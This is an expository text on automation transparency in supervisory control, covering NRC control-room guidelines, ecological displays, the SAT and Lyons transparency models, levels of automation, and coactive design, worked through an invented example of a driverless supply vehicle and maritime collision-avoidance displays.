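It is hard to know when an automated system should announce what it is doing. Woods and Sarter think that a sound every time an aircraft's trim moved might well be too much, because most trim movements are routine. They also warn against messages that interrupt more serious work, when the crew may first want to silence them. The NRC recommends letting operators decide when to deal with a message, unless it is important to their awareness of the situation or requires them to intervene. Spoken messages also need a written copy, because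 a busy operator may miss half of what is said and have no record of it.

### Trends and logs

A trend graph plots a value over time, so it shows which way the value is moving and how fast. At minute 10, a graph of the valve's position would show a steady climb from 40 percent. The NRC suggests putting the goal on the graph too, so that operators can see whether the automation is getting closer to it. A trend graph helps only if the designer has chosen a variable that reveals what the automation is doing, and a graph of the tank's level would be flat for the first hour.

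Activity logs show the order of events. They are especially useful to a supervisor who has just arrived or returned from another task. The NRC recommends that computer-based procedures, which guide operators through a sequence of steps, keep a record of the path taken that operators can call up. Times beside the steps help people who analyse an incident later. When automation carries out tasks but waits for approval to continue, the guidelines recommend showing both completed and remaining tasks.

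A log can also help when the display fails. The NRC suggests that a procedure system could print a status sheet every minute. If the computer stopped, the crew could take the latest sheet and continue on paper from the right place.

Software often logs events under the names of the internal functions that produced them, which mean little to a reader who doesn't know the code. Hebert recommends naming events after what they mean to someone who knows the product, and keeping the technical name as extra detail. In a plant, an operator would learn more from "inlet valve opened to hold tank level" than from the controller's code number and a new value.

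### Ecological displays

In ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed, the designer identifies the constraints that govern the process and draws them as shapes. The picture then looks wrong when something breaks a constraint.

For the tank, the constraint is that inflow minus outflow must equal the change in the amount of water. A display could show this with a horizontal bar above the tank for the inflow, another below it for the outflow, and a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. If more water flows in than out, it slants, and the level should be rising.

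At minute 10 of the leak, the inflow is 50 litres a minute and the metered outflow is still 40. The line slants, but the level does not move. The operator can see without arithmetic that 10 litres a minute are unaccounted for. If a customer had drawn more water, both bars would have grown and the line would have stayed vertical. The operator can therefore use the shape to tell a leak from extra demand, which they could not do with the valve reading.

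The display needs a flow meter on each side, and a faulty meter would slant the line just as a leak would. It shows the state of the tank but not how much travel the valve has left, so the designer would still have to add the controller's effort and limits.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a test of an ecological display that Jamieson (2007) designed for the petrochemical industry. The display grouped information by its physical, functional and task content. People who used it performed better and were better at diagnosing faults than those who used the existing process display. This is encouraging, but the new display differed in both organisation and appearance, so the comparison does not show how much the shapes contributed.

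The method is also used outside plants. Cha and colleagues also describe RAPTOR, a military command interface that displays properties of units such as their ammunition, weapons and vehicle speed. Its designer has fewer firm constraints to base the display on, because no conservation law governs a battle as strictly as one governs the water in a tank.

### Guidance for control rooms

The NRC's guidelines combine many of these techniques. They recommend a top-level display that shows operators the automation's status very quickly and lets them move down to more detail when they need it. They also recommend graphics that need little interpretation, which is also the aim of ecological displays. The University of New Hampshire's *Monitoring*, a guide to visual display design, similarly recommends a single unobscured screen for essential monitoring, with the key information visible without clicking.

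At the more detailed levels, the NRC wants operators to have access to the automation's goals, progress, inputs and the process or reasoning it is using. When people and automation share a task, the display should also identify who is responsible for what. Automation should send a message when it meets an obstacle, needs information it cannot obtain itself, or faces conditions outside the range where it works reliably.

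These are criteria for reviewing a design, not legal requirements, so NRC staff can accept a control room that departs from them. O'Hara and colleagues classified the kinds of automation in use, reviewed research on how people work with it, and derived general principles. They based the guidelines on those principles and the research, not mainly on tests of finished displays.

They acknowledge that some of that research was thin. There was much less work on designing interfaces for automation than on subjects such as trust, and it dealt with very general features. In many of the studies they reviewed, students did fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Professional operators in a nuclear control room have more training and far more to watch, so a display that helped the students might not help the operators. The reasoning behind the leaking-tank guideline is sound, but a designer can't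 tell from it which drawing of the tank will be quickest for operators to understand.

Showing operators how reliable automation is would be useful, but it is difficult for some kinds of automation. The NRC suggests a colour code that turns green when conditions suit the automation, yellow when they depart from what its designers expected, and red when operators can no longer rely on it. An engineer can define those colours for a controller with a known operating range. O'Hara and colleagues admit that it is much harder to quantify the reliability of automation that assesses a situation or plans a response. In those cases, a green light could encourage operators to trust a judgement whose reliability nobody has a good way to measure.

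The NRC has since published a new edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026). It adds a section on how the parts of a control room fit together, but does not list the automation section as updated. Adaptive automation can shift tasks between people and machines as conditions change. In a separate review, the NRC found its existing guidance sufficient for assessing how operators monitor such systems and detect their failures, but insufficient for assessing the conditions that trigger a shift.

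## Models of what automation should disclose

The NRC's guidelines list dozens of things to display, most of them for controllers whose rules an engineer can write down. Automation that makes plans, such as a vehicle that picks its own route, has far more information that a screen could show. Researchers have proposed several models for deciding which of it the supervisor should see. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson compared four of them as guides to what designers should disclose, how and when.

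The best-known model is Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). Skraaning and colleagues, who are among its critics, wrote in 2020 that it had dominated human factors research on transparency for more than five years.

### Purpose, process and performance

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the US Army report that introduced the SAT model, starts from a list by the human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See of what trust in automation depends on. The list consists of the automation's purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended), process (whether its algorithm suits the task) and performance (how reliable, predictable and capable it is).

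The operator of an unmanned vehicle that looks for threats along a route should know that the vehicle's purpose is to detect threats, whether it identifies them or only watches an area, and in which terrain it tends to fail.

In 2012 Lee proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form such as a single graphic. The history matters because one success is weak evidence that automation is reliable. For example, a supervisor should be more suspicious of a route planner's advice if four of its last five detours ended at a locked gate.

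Lee's list is more useful for deciding how far to rely on a machine in general than for deciding within a minute whether to accept one proposal, because it has no separate item for the proposal's consequences.

### The three levels of the SAT model

In this literature an agent is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Chen and colleagues sort what its interface should show into three levels:

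- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent takes into account.
- Level 3 is what the agent projects will happen, how likely it is to succeed or fail, and how uncertain the projection is.

The SAT model describes what the screen should show the operator. Its levels correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's model of the operator's situation awareness.

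An invented case shows the difference between the levels. At 13:00 a driverless supply vehicle is taking water to a field hospital along River Road. The road ahead has flooded, and the vehicle proposes a detour along Ridge Road. A supervisor watching several vehicles has to approve the change.

| SAT level | What the screen would say |
|---|---|
| 1: state, goal and proposed action | Taking water to the field hospital, due 14:00. On River Road, 18 km to go. Fuel 23 litres. Proposed: turn left onto Ridge Road in 2 km. |
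| 2: reasoning | River Road is under 60 cm of water at the bridge. This vehicle can cross 40 cm. Waiting for the water to fall would miss the deadline. Ridge Road is 13 km longer but dry. |
| 3: projected outcome | Expected arrival 13:50, possibly between 13:40 and 14:05. Chance of arriving on time 80 percent. Fuel on arrival 9 litres. |

A supervisor who sees only level 1 knows that the vehicle proposes to leave its planned road, and must either accept the proposal without knowing the reason for it or investigate. Level 2 helps a supervisor who has just heard that engineers have pumped the bridge clear, because it shows that the proposal is based on an outdated reading. Level 3 helps a supervisor who cares most about the deadline and could send a second vehicle as a backup.

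Chen and colleagues do not think every display needs all three SAT levels. The levels are "simply different aspects" and do not build on one another as Endsley's do. They suggest that an operator in an urgent situation may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. If the vehicle were ten seconds from the junction, "Turn left onto Ridge Road, arriving 13:50" might be enough.

Like Sheridan and Hennessy, they warn against treating transparency as a way to win people's trust: "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." The designers want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability, so that people accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

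The report gives more advice on presenting level 3 than the other levels because people read probabilities badly. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold improvement. People also tend to take more risks when they see a choice in terms of losses, so a supervisor who reads "20 percent chance of arriving late" might be more tempted to gamble on River Road than one who reads "80 percent chance of arriving on time". Chen and colleagues recommend describing military outcomes in terms of success, and using ranges or graphics where a bare probability would confuse. Designers who follow this advice still influence the decision, since neither wording is neutral.

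### The two-way version

In the 2014 model, information flows from the agent to the operator. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), which proposes its own framework, criticises the model for neglecting what the AI needs to know about the person. The model's developers had already tried to fill this gap in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a Dynamic SAT model in which people and agents both share their goals, reasoning and projections.

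The new model also describes how the three levels affect one another inside the agent. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what outcomes the agent should expect. When an outcome differs from the projection, the agent revises its reasoning or picks a new plan. The human can correct this process at any level through a "privileged loop."

Suppose the hospital has told the supervisor that the water can arrive as late as 16:00, but the vehicle has no access to this information. Under the two-way model, the supervisor can open the level 2 reasoning and change the deadline. The vehicle could then wait for the flood to go down, so it might propose stopping at the junction and give a new arrival time. If the screen had shown only the proposed turn, the supervisor would have had no reason to think that the deadline had led to it.

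The two-way version therefore adds some of the directability that Christoffersen and Woods wanted alongside observability. But this version was a proposal. The experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review in support of the SAT model tested agents that mainly reported to people, leaving the effect of two-way communication to future studies.

### Lyons's model

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), published a year before the SAT model, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research argues that transparency should run in both directions. He distinguishes robot-to-human transparency, the information a robot gives people about itself and its surroundings, from robot-of-human transparency, the information it gives them about its understanding of those people. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes the SAT model and Lyons's model as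 the two main approaches to transparency, the first organised by levels and the second by dimensions.

Robot-to-human transparency consists of four models. The intentional model explains why the robot exists and the broad principles it follows, including whether it would ever override a person's order. The task model covers the robot's current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The analytical model explains how the robot reaches decisions, and the environment model covers the conditions it has detected, such as terrain, weather and time limits.

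Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the robot has reported that it is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base.

Robot-of-human transparency has two parts. The teamwork model describes who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the person's workload, emotions and physical condition. For example, a robot that detects overload might offer to take on more work.

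The flooded road would produce a different set of messages under this model:

| Part of Lyons's model | What the system would tell the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Intentional | This vehicle delivers supplies without a driver. It will refuse an order to enter water deeper than 40 cm. |
| Task | Stage 2 of 3: travelling to the hospital, 18 km to go. Next step: turn onto Ridge Road. Steering is less precise on gravel. |
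| Analytical | The route planner combines road maps with readings from roadside water sensors. |
| Environment | 60 cm of water at the bridge. Heavy rain until 15:00. One hour to the deadline. |
| Teamwork | The vehicle drives and proposes routes. You approve changes of route. |
| Human state | You have four requests waiting and have not answered for two minutes. Should the vehicle choose its own route? |

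Lyons expects training to convey much of this information, especially the intentional and analytical parts. He does not suggest that supervisors read all of it at every junction, and few would want to. A supervisor who has learned that the planner depends on roadside sensors can infer that a sensor failure will affect it, even if the screen never mentions the sensors.

The human state message could also let the supervisor correct the system. If they see that it has counted two minutes of silence as overload, they can tell it that they were on the phone to the hospital. The drawbacks are that the system has to monitor its user and that it adds one more message for a person who may really be overloaded.

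### Overlaps and gaps

In all of the models, the automation should disclose its purpose or goal, something about how it reaches decisions, and some indication of how well it works. But the same word can refer to different things. Lee's "purpose" is what the designers built the vehicle for, while in SAT level 1 it is the current goal, in this case reaching the hospital by 14:00. Lyons separates the two, putting the designers' purpose in the intentional model and the current goal in the task model.

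The expected arrival time of 13:50 fits the SAT model's level for projected outcomes but has no obvious place in Lyons's scheme. Lyons does cover the division of labour and the supervisor's condition, which the 2014 SAT model leaves out.

A designer who has chosen the SAT model must still guess where some facts go. Chen and colleagues list "history of past performance" under both level 2 and level 3. Fuel is even harder to place. The amount in the tank belongs to level 1, the amount a plan needs belongs to level 2, and the amount left at the end sounds like level 3 because it is a projection. Yet one of their suggested graphics for level 2 shows how far a new plan would draw down the tank, which is also a projection.

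If the 60 cm flood reading is three hours old, its age is also hard to assign to a level. The 2014 report treats an old weather report as a limitation that the operator should see at level 3. In a later experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that advised people on rerouting a convoy, the modellers added the age of a report at level 2, as extra reasoning.

Like SAT, a model in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a volume of workshop proceedings, starts from Endsley, but it puts an agent's unexplained decision at level 0 and the input as the agent perceives it at level 1. The proposed turn onto Ridge Road would be at level 0 instead of SAT level 1, and the 60 cm reading would be at level 1 instead of SAT level 2. Two teams could therefore both report testing "level 1 transparency" after displaying very different information.

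The models also give little guidance on timing. The same workshop volume compares giving every user the same information in a fixed order with giving it on demand. A fixed order ensures that nobody misses an important fact, but may waste the time of people who already know it. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends adapting the transparency level to the user and the task, since people who know a task well can often infer what an agent intends from its visible actions. For example, a supervisor who has approved fifty detours may need to see only the map.

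### Problems with the evidence

Researchers verify a model like SAT by checking whether displays follow it, and validate it by checking whether those displays affect people as the model predicts. Skraaning and colleagues argue that weak verification has held back validation. If laboratories differ in what information they assign to each level, their combined results do not test a single model.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, shows how much the disclosed information varied across the five studies then available. All five began with a basic plan and added reasoning, but they differed in what they added next. One added statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Others added predicted outcomes, and the RoboLeader study added the age of a report.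 When one study found that uncertainty information raised trust and another found that it did not, the difference could have come from the information, the display or the task.

Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even among displays from the laboratory that created the model, and within single displays. They note that a later review by Bhaskara and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. One example comes from the squad-member experiments, in which people monitored a robot that accompanied soldiers. In the modellers' own account, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, although the model assigns reasoning to level 2.

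Another weakness is that the experiments added levels cumulatively. Participants typically saw level 1, then levels 1 and 2, then all three. If they did best with all three, the projections may have helped by themselves or only in combination with the reasoning. A designer who wants to shorten the display needs to know whether the projections work alone.

With three levels that can each be on or off, there are eight possible displays, and the cumulative design covers three of them. Some of the other five make little sense, such as a display that gives the reason for an action without naming the action. But another shows the action and its outcome without the reason, a combination Chen and colleagues recommended in 2014 for urgent decisions. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested it by 2017.

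Another missing display is a baseline with no disclosure. Skraaning and colleagues say that including one would test the model's predictions more thoroughly. Without it, an experiment can show that more disclosure works better than less, but not that the least informative display works better than no disclosure. In a later version of the vehicle-selection experiments, even the simplest display included reasoning, so the results could not show whether reasoning helped.

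### The case for the model

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues defend their model by citing results that improved as levels were added. In the vehicle-selection experiments, where people accepted or rejected an agent's plan, they made the best decisions with the fullest display, and this held in the replication. In the squad-member experiments, people understood and predicted the robot better with three levels than with two. The researchers found no increase in workload in either programme and conclude that the model remains an effective tool.

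This case is reasonable, and Skraaning and colleagues accept part of it. They consider the evidence on task performance and trust stronger than the rest, though still "fickle". They found few results on situation awareness, and those showed only weak effects. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, is somewhat more favourable. Some of the studies it covers found that situation awareness improved overall, while in others the result depended on how researchers implemented transparency and measured awareness.

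One result from the modellers' own work does not fit a simple rule of adding levels. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants, who had little information about the alternative route, made better choices and accepted advice less complacently when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent added that the report was an hour old. The modellers suggest that the age was ambiguous, since participants had to work out whether the fog would still be there. In the flooded-road case, "Report three hours old" could create the same difficulty. With "Report three hours old, and heavy rain has continued since", the supervisor would at least know which way to adjust.

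Bhaskara describes another study in which participants planned a route for soldiers and a robot. They used more fuel when the display added predictions, a higher level of information, than when it stopped at reasoning.

### Theory or checklist

The SAT model falls short of a theory of transparency because it does not predict which information improves which outcome, and under what conditions, firmly enough for an experiment to prove it wrong. Designers may leave out a level when the situation calls for it, but the model's only example of such a situation is time pressure. If a level fails to help in an experiment, one can always conclude that the task did not require it.

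Its statements about trust have a similar problem. If trust should follow reliability, higher average trust is not by itself a success. In the RoboLeader experiment, participants reported more trust in the two conditions where they performed worse. A proper test would vary the agent's reliability and check that trust rises and falls with it. The model's statements about workload are no clearer. The 2014 report predicted that extra information would increase workload, at least in part, yet the later review cites the absence of an increase as support for the model.

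The model's explanation for why transparency helps is also largely untested. Transparency is supposed to give people an accurate mental picture of the agent, so that they trust it appropriately and perform better. Bhaskara found that only one of the five studies measured situation awareness and that none directly tested whether people's mental pictures improved. Better performance fits this explanation, but a display could also help simply by making people slow down and compare the options.

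For now, the SAT model and Lyons's are best used as checklists to catch things designers might forget. If Boeing's designers had applied the SAT levels to MCAS, they would have had reason to show what the software was doing, why, and how far the stabiliser would move if nobody intervened. Lyons's analytical model would have added the reliance on a single sensor. But neither model would have helped them choose which of these facts to show a crew that already had several warnings to deal with.

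To choose what the automation should disclose, a designer has to know what the supervisor is supposed to do with the information. Lyons's teamwork model requires the system to show who does what, but Lyons does not use this to work out what else the screen should contain. The coactive design model starts with how people and automation depend on each other.

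## How the division of work decides what must be shown

Designers need to know how the work is divided between the supervisor and the automation before they can decide what to display. In the flooded-road example, the supervisor had to approve the detour along Ridge Road. If the vehicle could change roads without approval, the supervisor would need a different screen, because there would be no proposal to answer and less time to object.

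### Stages and levels of automation

For a long time designers divided work by comparing what people and machines are each good at. The best-known comparison is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) repeats two objections to it. Dividing work this way tends to give people the leftover tasks and the long monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. It also treats abilities as fixed, although whether a person or a machine performs better often depends on the circumstances. A camera that reads road signs better than a driver on a clear day may read them worse in snow.

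*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The supply vehicle senses, analyses and drives with almost no help, but it only proposes decisions.

The usual scale of automation levels has ten steps and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators. At step 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From step 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. Steps 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. At step 7 the computer always reports what it did, at step 8 it reports if the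 person asks, and at step 9 it reports if its own rules call for it. The scale therefore mixes how much the machine does with how much it discloses. A vehicle at step 9 could drive exactly as it would at step 7 and leave its supervisor much worse informed.

The four stages are more useful for choosing what to display. When a machine does the sensing, the supervisor needs to know which data it has, how old the data are and what it cannot detect. When it does the analysing, the supervisor needs its conclusion and enough raw data to question it. A machine that decides should show the options it rejected, and one that acts should show whether the process is responding. If a person keeps a stage, the display has to supply the information they need for it, so a supervisor who chooses the route needs a map of the alternatives.

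Parasuraman and colleagues meant the stages as a guide to which functions to automate. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023), Van de Merwe, a researcher at the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV, also uses them to ask which information the system should disclose to its supervisor.

### Three supervisory roles

According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, experiments on transparency typically put people in one of three roles: responding to the automation's proposals, supervising it and intervening when necessary, or only monitoring it. How fast the information must arrive depends on what the person can do with it. A supervisor needs time to notice a message, understand it, decide what to do and give a command, and the machine needs time to carry it out, all before the automation's action becomes hard to undo.

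Suppose first that the supervisor accepts or refuses the automation's proposals. The supply vehicle is 2 km from the junction and averages about 37 km an hour, so the supervisor has a little over three minutes to answer. They need to see the proposal, the reason for it, the likely results of accepting and refusing, the time left, and what the vehicle will do if they don't answer. If it stops at the junction, a late answer causes some delay, but if it turns, not answering has the same effect as accepting.

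If the vehicle instead turns by itself unless the supervisor stops it, nobody prompts the supervisor, so they have to notice the change of plan themselves. If they watch six vehicles for 20 seconds each, 100 seconds can pass between looks at this vehicle, and half of the three minutes may be gone. An announcement when the plan changes would give them nearly the full three minutes. The supervisor can still recall the vehicle after the turn, but every kilometre it has travelled along Ridge Road then adds two to the journey. The display should therefore mark the last point at which changing the plan adds little distance, next to the control for changing it.

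A clerk at the field hospital who can see the vehicle's progress but cannot command it is only monitoring. Van de Merwe warns that transparency has limited effect when people have no means of control, and the clerk has little use for the depth of water at the bridge. But the clerk can order water from another supplier. If the hospital will run out at 14:15 and that supplier needs 40 minutes, the clerk has to learn of a serious delay by 13:35. An expected arrival time that updates every five minutes is good enough for this.

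Many people who supposedly only monitor automation have the important power to call somebody who can intervene. They need to recognise early enough when to call, so that the other person has time to take in the situation. A designer who treats them as spectators will probably give them the information too late.

### From dependencies to requirements

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) look at individual tasks rather than whole roles, and ask how the people and machines involved in each task depend on each other. A dependency is hard if one party cannot do the task without the other, and soft if help would make the work faster or more reliable. A warning to watch your step is an example of this optional help. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage soft dependencies.

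Each way of dividing the work can create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way, for example, must then tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues sort the resulting requirements into observability, directability and predictability. Christoffersen and Woods asked for the first two, but here observability also covers what each party knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, and directability includes suggestions and warnings as well as commands. Predictability means that each party's actions are predictable enough for others to rely on when planning their own. All three requirements apply to the person as well as the machine.

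The analysis has five steps:

1. Break the activity into tasks, and list the knowledge, sensing, skills and decisions that each task takes.
2. For each arrangement worth considering, name the party that performs the task and the parties that could support it.
3. Rate the performer green if it can do the task, yellow if it can do it but not with full reliability, orange if it has some of the ability but not enough, and red if it has none. Rate each supporter on a separate scale: red if it cannot help, orange if its help is indispensable, yellow if it would add reliability and green if it would add efficiency.
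4. Read along the rows to find where one party lacks something that another can provide.
5. For each dependency that the team decides to support, write down who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, while a person usually could. The person therefore had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask reliably before continuing, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

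The supply vehicle could meet a similar problem after a storm has brought down branches on Ridge Road. The ratings here are invented.

| Task | Vehicle performs | Supervisor supports | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object on the road | Green | Red: video arrives too late to help | Nothing for the supervisor. The sensors must be good enough alone. |
| Judge whether the vehicle can drive over it | Yellow: sometimes takes a trunk for a leafy branch | Yellow: can usually tell from a picture | Observe: a picture with a scale. Predict: the vehicle always stops and asks. Direct: "drive over" or "stay". |
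| Push it aside | Orange: can push up to 30 kg | Orange: can send a crew for heavier objects | Observe: size and position of the object. Predict: when the vehicle will give up. Direct: "wait for the crew". |
| Plan a way round | Green | Green: may know a shorter track | Observe: the planned path. Direct: mark a track to use or avoid. |

Suppose the designers now improve the vehicle's software and move one task, the judgement in the second row, from the supervisor to the vehicle. The vehicle no longer stops and waits for an answer, so the picture and the question disappear from the screen. The supervisor instead needs the vehicle's judgement, the object's height shown next to the vehicle's ground clearance, some indication of how certain the judgement is, a countdown and a stop button.

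The old arrangement had no time limit because the vehicle stood still until someone answered. Suppose that the vehicle detects an object 40 metres ahead, travels at 5 metres a second and needs 10 metres to stop. The supervisor has six seconds to overrule it, but might need ten if they are looking at another vehicle. Halving the speed would give them at least twelve seconds but make deliveries slower. If the designers will not accept slower deliveries, they should rate the supervisor's support red and make the vehicle's judgement reliable enough without it, because a supervisor who needs ten seconds cannot press the stop button in time.

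The change also affects the last row. A supervisor who judged twenty branches in a morning had a good idea of which roads were passable. Once the vehicle makes those judgements, the supervisor loses that knowledge and gives worse advice on detours, unless the map shows where the branches are.

Designers can use the table to find dependencies and then choose which ones to support. Johnson and colleagues ask only for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen relationships.

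### A robot that could not check its grip

Johnson and colleagues ran into this problem themselves in 2013 at the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated DARPA contest. Operators controlled a humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve.

The team tried to automate the grasping and lifting by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. The robot could not check whether it had gripped the hose, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check either. After many failures, the team made the script run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could now see a bad grip coming but could respond only by abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change a step, repeat it or skip it.

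The operator ran an average of ten scripts in each attempt at the hose task. Only half of the scripts ran without intervention. In each attempt, the operator paused scripts about nine times to check on the robot and corrected about seven actions. Eight of the fifty scripts failed altogether, and the team recovered from all eight. The pauses and corrections suggest that the operator used the information on the display, though the team did not repeat the contest without it.

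Operators could also preview arm movements by dragging a virtual arm to the position they wanted. The virtual arm turned red if the real arm could not get there. They used this method for 99 percent of their arm commands. But the team had kept an older control that moved each joint separately, and without it they would have failed three of the five hose attempts.

The team finished first of 26 with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is decent evidence that a system designed around dependencies can work, but a contest cannot show how much of the result came from the design method and how much from the skill of the programmers and the operator. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

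### Finding out what operators need to know

Analysts get the ratings and requirements in such a table by interviewing operators, observing them at work, and using more structured methods. They don't rely on interviews alone because experienced operators often leave out what they do by habit.

Goal-directed task analysis starts with the operator's goals. For each goal, the analyst lists the decisions the operator has to make, and for each decision, the information needed to perceive the situation, understand it and predict how it will develop. A navigator's goal might be to avoid a collision, and one of the decisions is whether to give way. To decide, the navigator needs to know the other ship's bearing, type and speed, what the collision regulations require, and how close the two ships will pass. Sharma interviewed seven experienced merchant navigators to study their needs in this way.

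Hierarchical task analysis breaks a job into steps and substeps. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* applies it to operators in a shore control centre and uses the result to look for ways those operators could fail.

Cognitive work analysis, the tradition behind ecological displays, starts with the constraints on the work: what the system is for, which functions serve that purpose and what equipment is available. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* recommends it for emergencies and military operations, where workers often have to abandon their plans. A list of decisions helps only with those the analyst foresaw, but constraints such as a bridge's load limit or a ship's turning circle still apply in unforeseen situations.

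### Supervising a ship that avoids collisions

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, uses one of these analyses to design a display. A navigator supervises the automation, which detects other ships, works out which ones its own ship might hit, and steers clear of them.

For the task analysis, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the collision regulations. They analysed the job both as navigators do it now and as they would do it as supervisors. This was wise because today's navigators know what they need to steer a ship, which differs somewhat from what they would need to judge a machine that steers it.

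The analysis produced a long list of information but did not rank it by importance. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues sorted the list by the four stages of automation and then reversed their order. They reasoned that although the computer senses before it decides, a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship will avoid the collision.

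The first layer of their display therefore shows the decision. On a radar picture of two ships meeting head-on, it draws the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes in three steps and adds the letters "GW", for "give way". The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

The second layer adds the analysis. It colours the ship on a collision course red and another ship that matters to the manoeuvre orange. A ring around the supervised ship marks where it has room to turn. The third layer adds the input data, including the state of the system's sensors and labels for every vessel it has detected.

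The order suits a supervisor who has to judge a decision quickly. It is less suited to someone about to take the helm, who must also do the sensing and analysing and will want to see the rest of the traffic from the start. It could also mislead. If the radar has missed a fishing boat, the planned track looks safe, and the only hint of trouble may be a sensor warning in the third layer. A designer could reduce this risk by moving sensor faults up to the first layer.

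Van de Merwe and colleagues present the order as plausible, but they had not yet measured whether it was right. They revised the layers in a workshop with two licensed navigators, who looked at five traffic situations and described what they thought the system was going to do. This was a good question because it tests whether people can predict what the system will do, not whether they agree with it. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, another team also developed layers, made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators.

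### Operators, maintainers and investigators

A screen that works for the operator can be nearly useless to the person who repairs the system. On Lion Air flight 610, the pilots needed to know within seconds what MCAS was doing. The engineer who worked on the plane the night before needed to know that the two sensors disagreed, but could have taken an hour to find out. The accident investigators had months, and needed to know the order of every MCAS activation and crew response.

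Maintainers mostly look for patterns across many trips. If the supply vehicle's depth sensor reads 5 cm too low, a supervisor is unlikely to notice during a single crossing. A technician who graphs the sensor's readings from fifty crossings against those of roadside sensors would see the error at once, but the same graph on the supervisor's screen would only distract them from the road.

An investigator needs exact times, the software version, the system's input data and the commands it issued. The system should also record what the supervisor's screen displayed and which controls the supervisor used. If it stores only its own calculations, the investigator cannot tell whether the supervisor ignored a warning or never received one.

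For AI agents, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly distinguishes steering, in which users set the task, limits and permissions before the agent starts; monitoring, which helps users notice serious failures during the work; and auditing, which reconstructs afterward what the agent did. Thorough logs support auditing, but a log opened the next day can't help someone who had to press "stop" within a minute.

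### The dispute over levels of automation

Human factors researchers broadly agree that the division of work matters, but not on whether levels of automation describe it well enough to help designers. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute in 2018.

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop the framework, opened the issue by defending it. He admitted that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he stood by the framework partly because it is convenient and partly because designers have nothing better.

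Kaber's (2019) remedy, in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, is to add to each level a description of how people respond to it, covering performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. He tried this on the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, he would give the driver more to do, particularly in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

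Jamieson and Skraaning, whose work on transparency comes from nuclear control rooms, doubt that detail will help. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which had found that levels of automation predict human performance reasonably well. Only four of its 18 studies used anyone other than students. They took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. As automation increased, routine performance on the main task improved in one of the five studies, got worse in one and showed no trend in three. Situation awareness rose with automation in their own experiment, but none of the others found a link.

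They accept that the predictions may hold for simple work. For complex work, they conclude, the evidence is close to absent.

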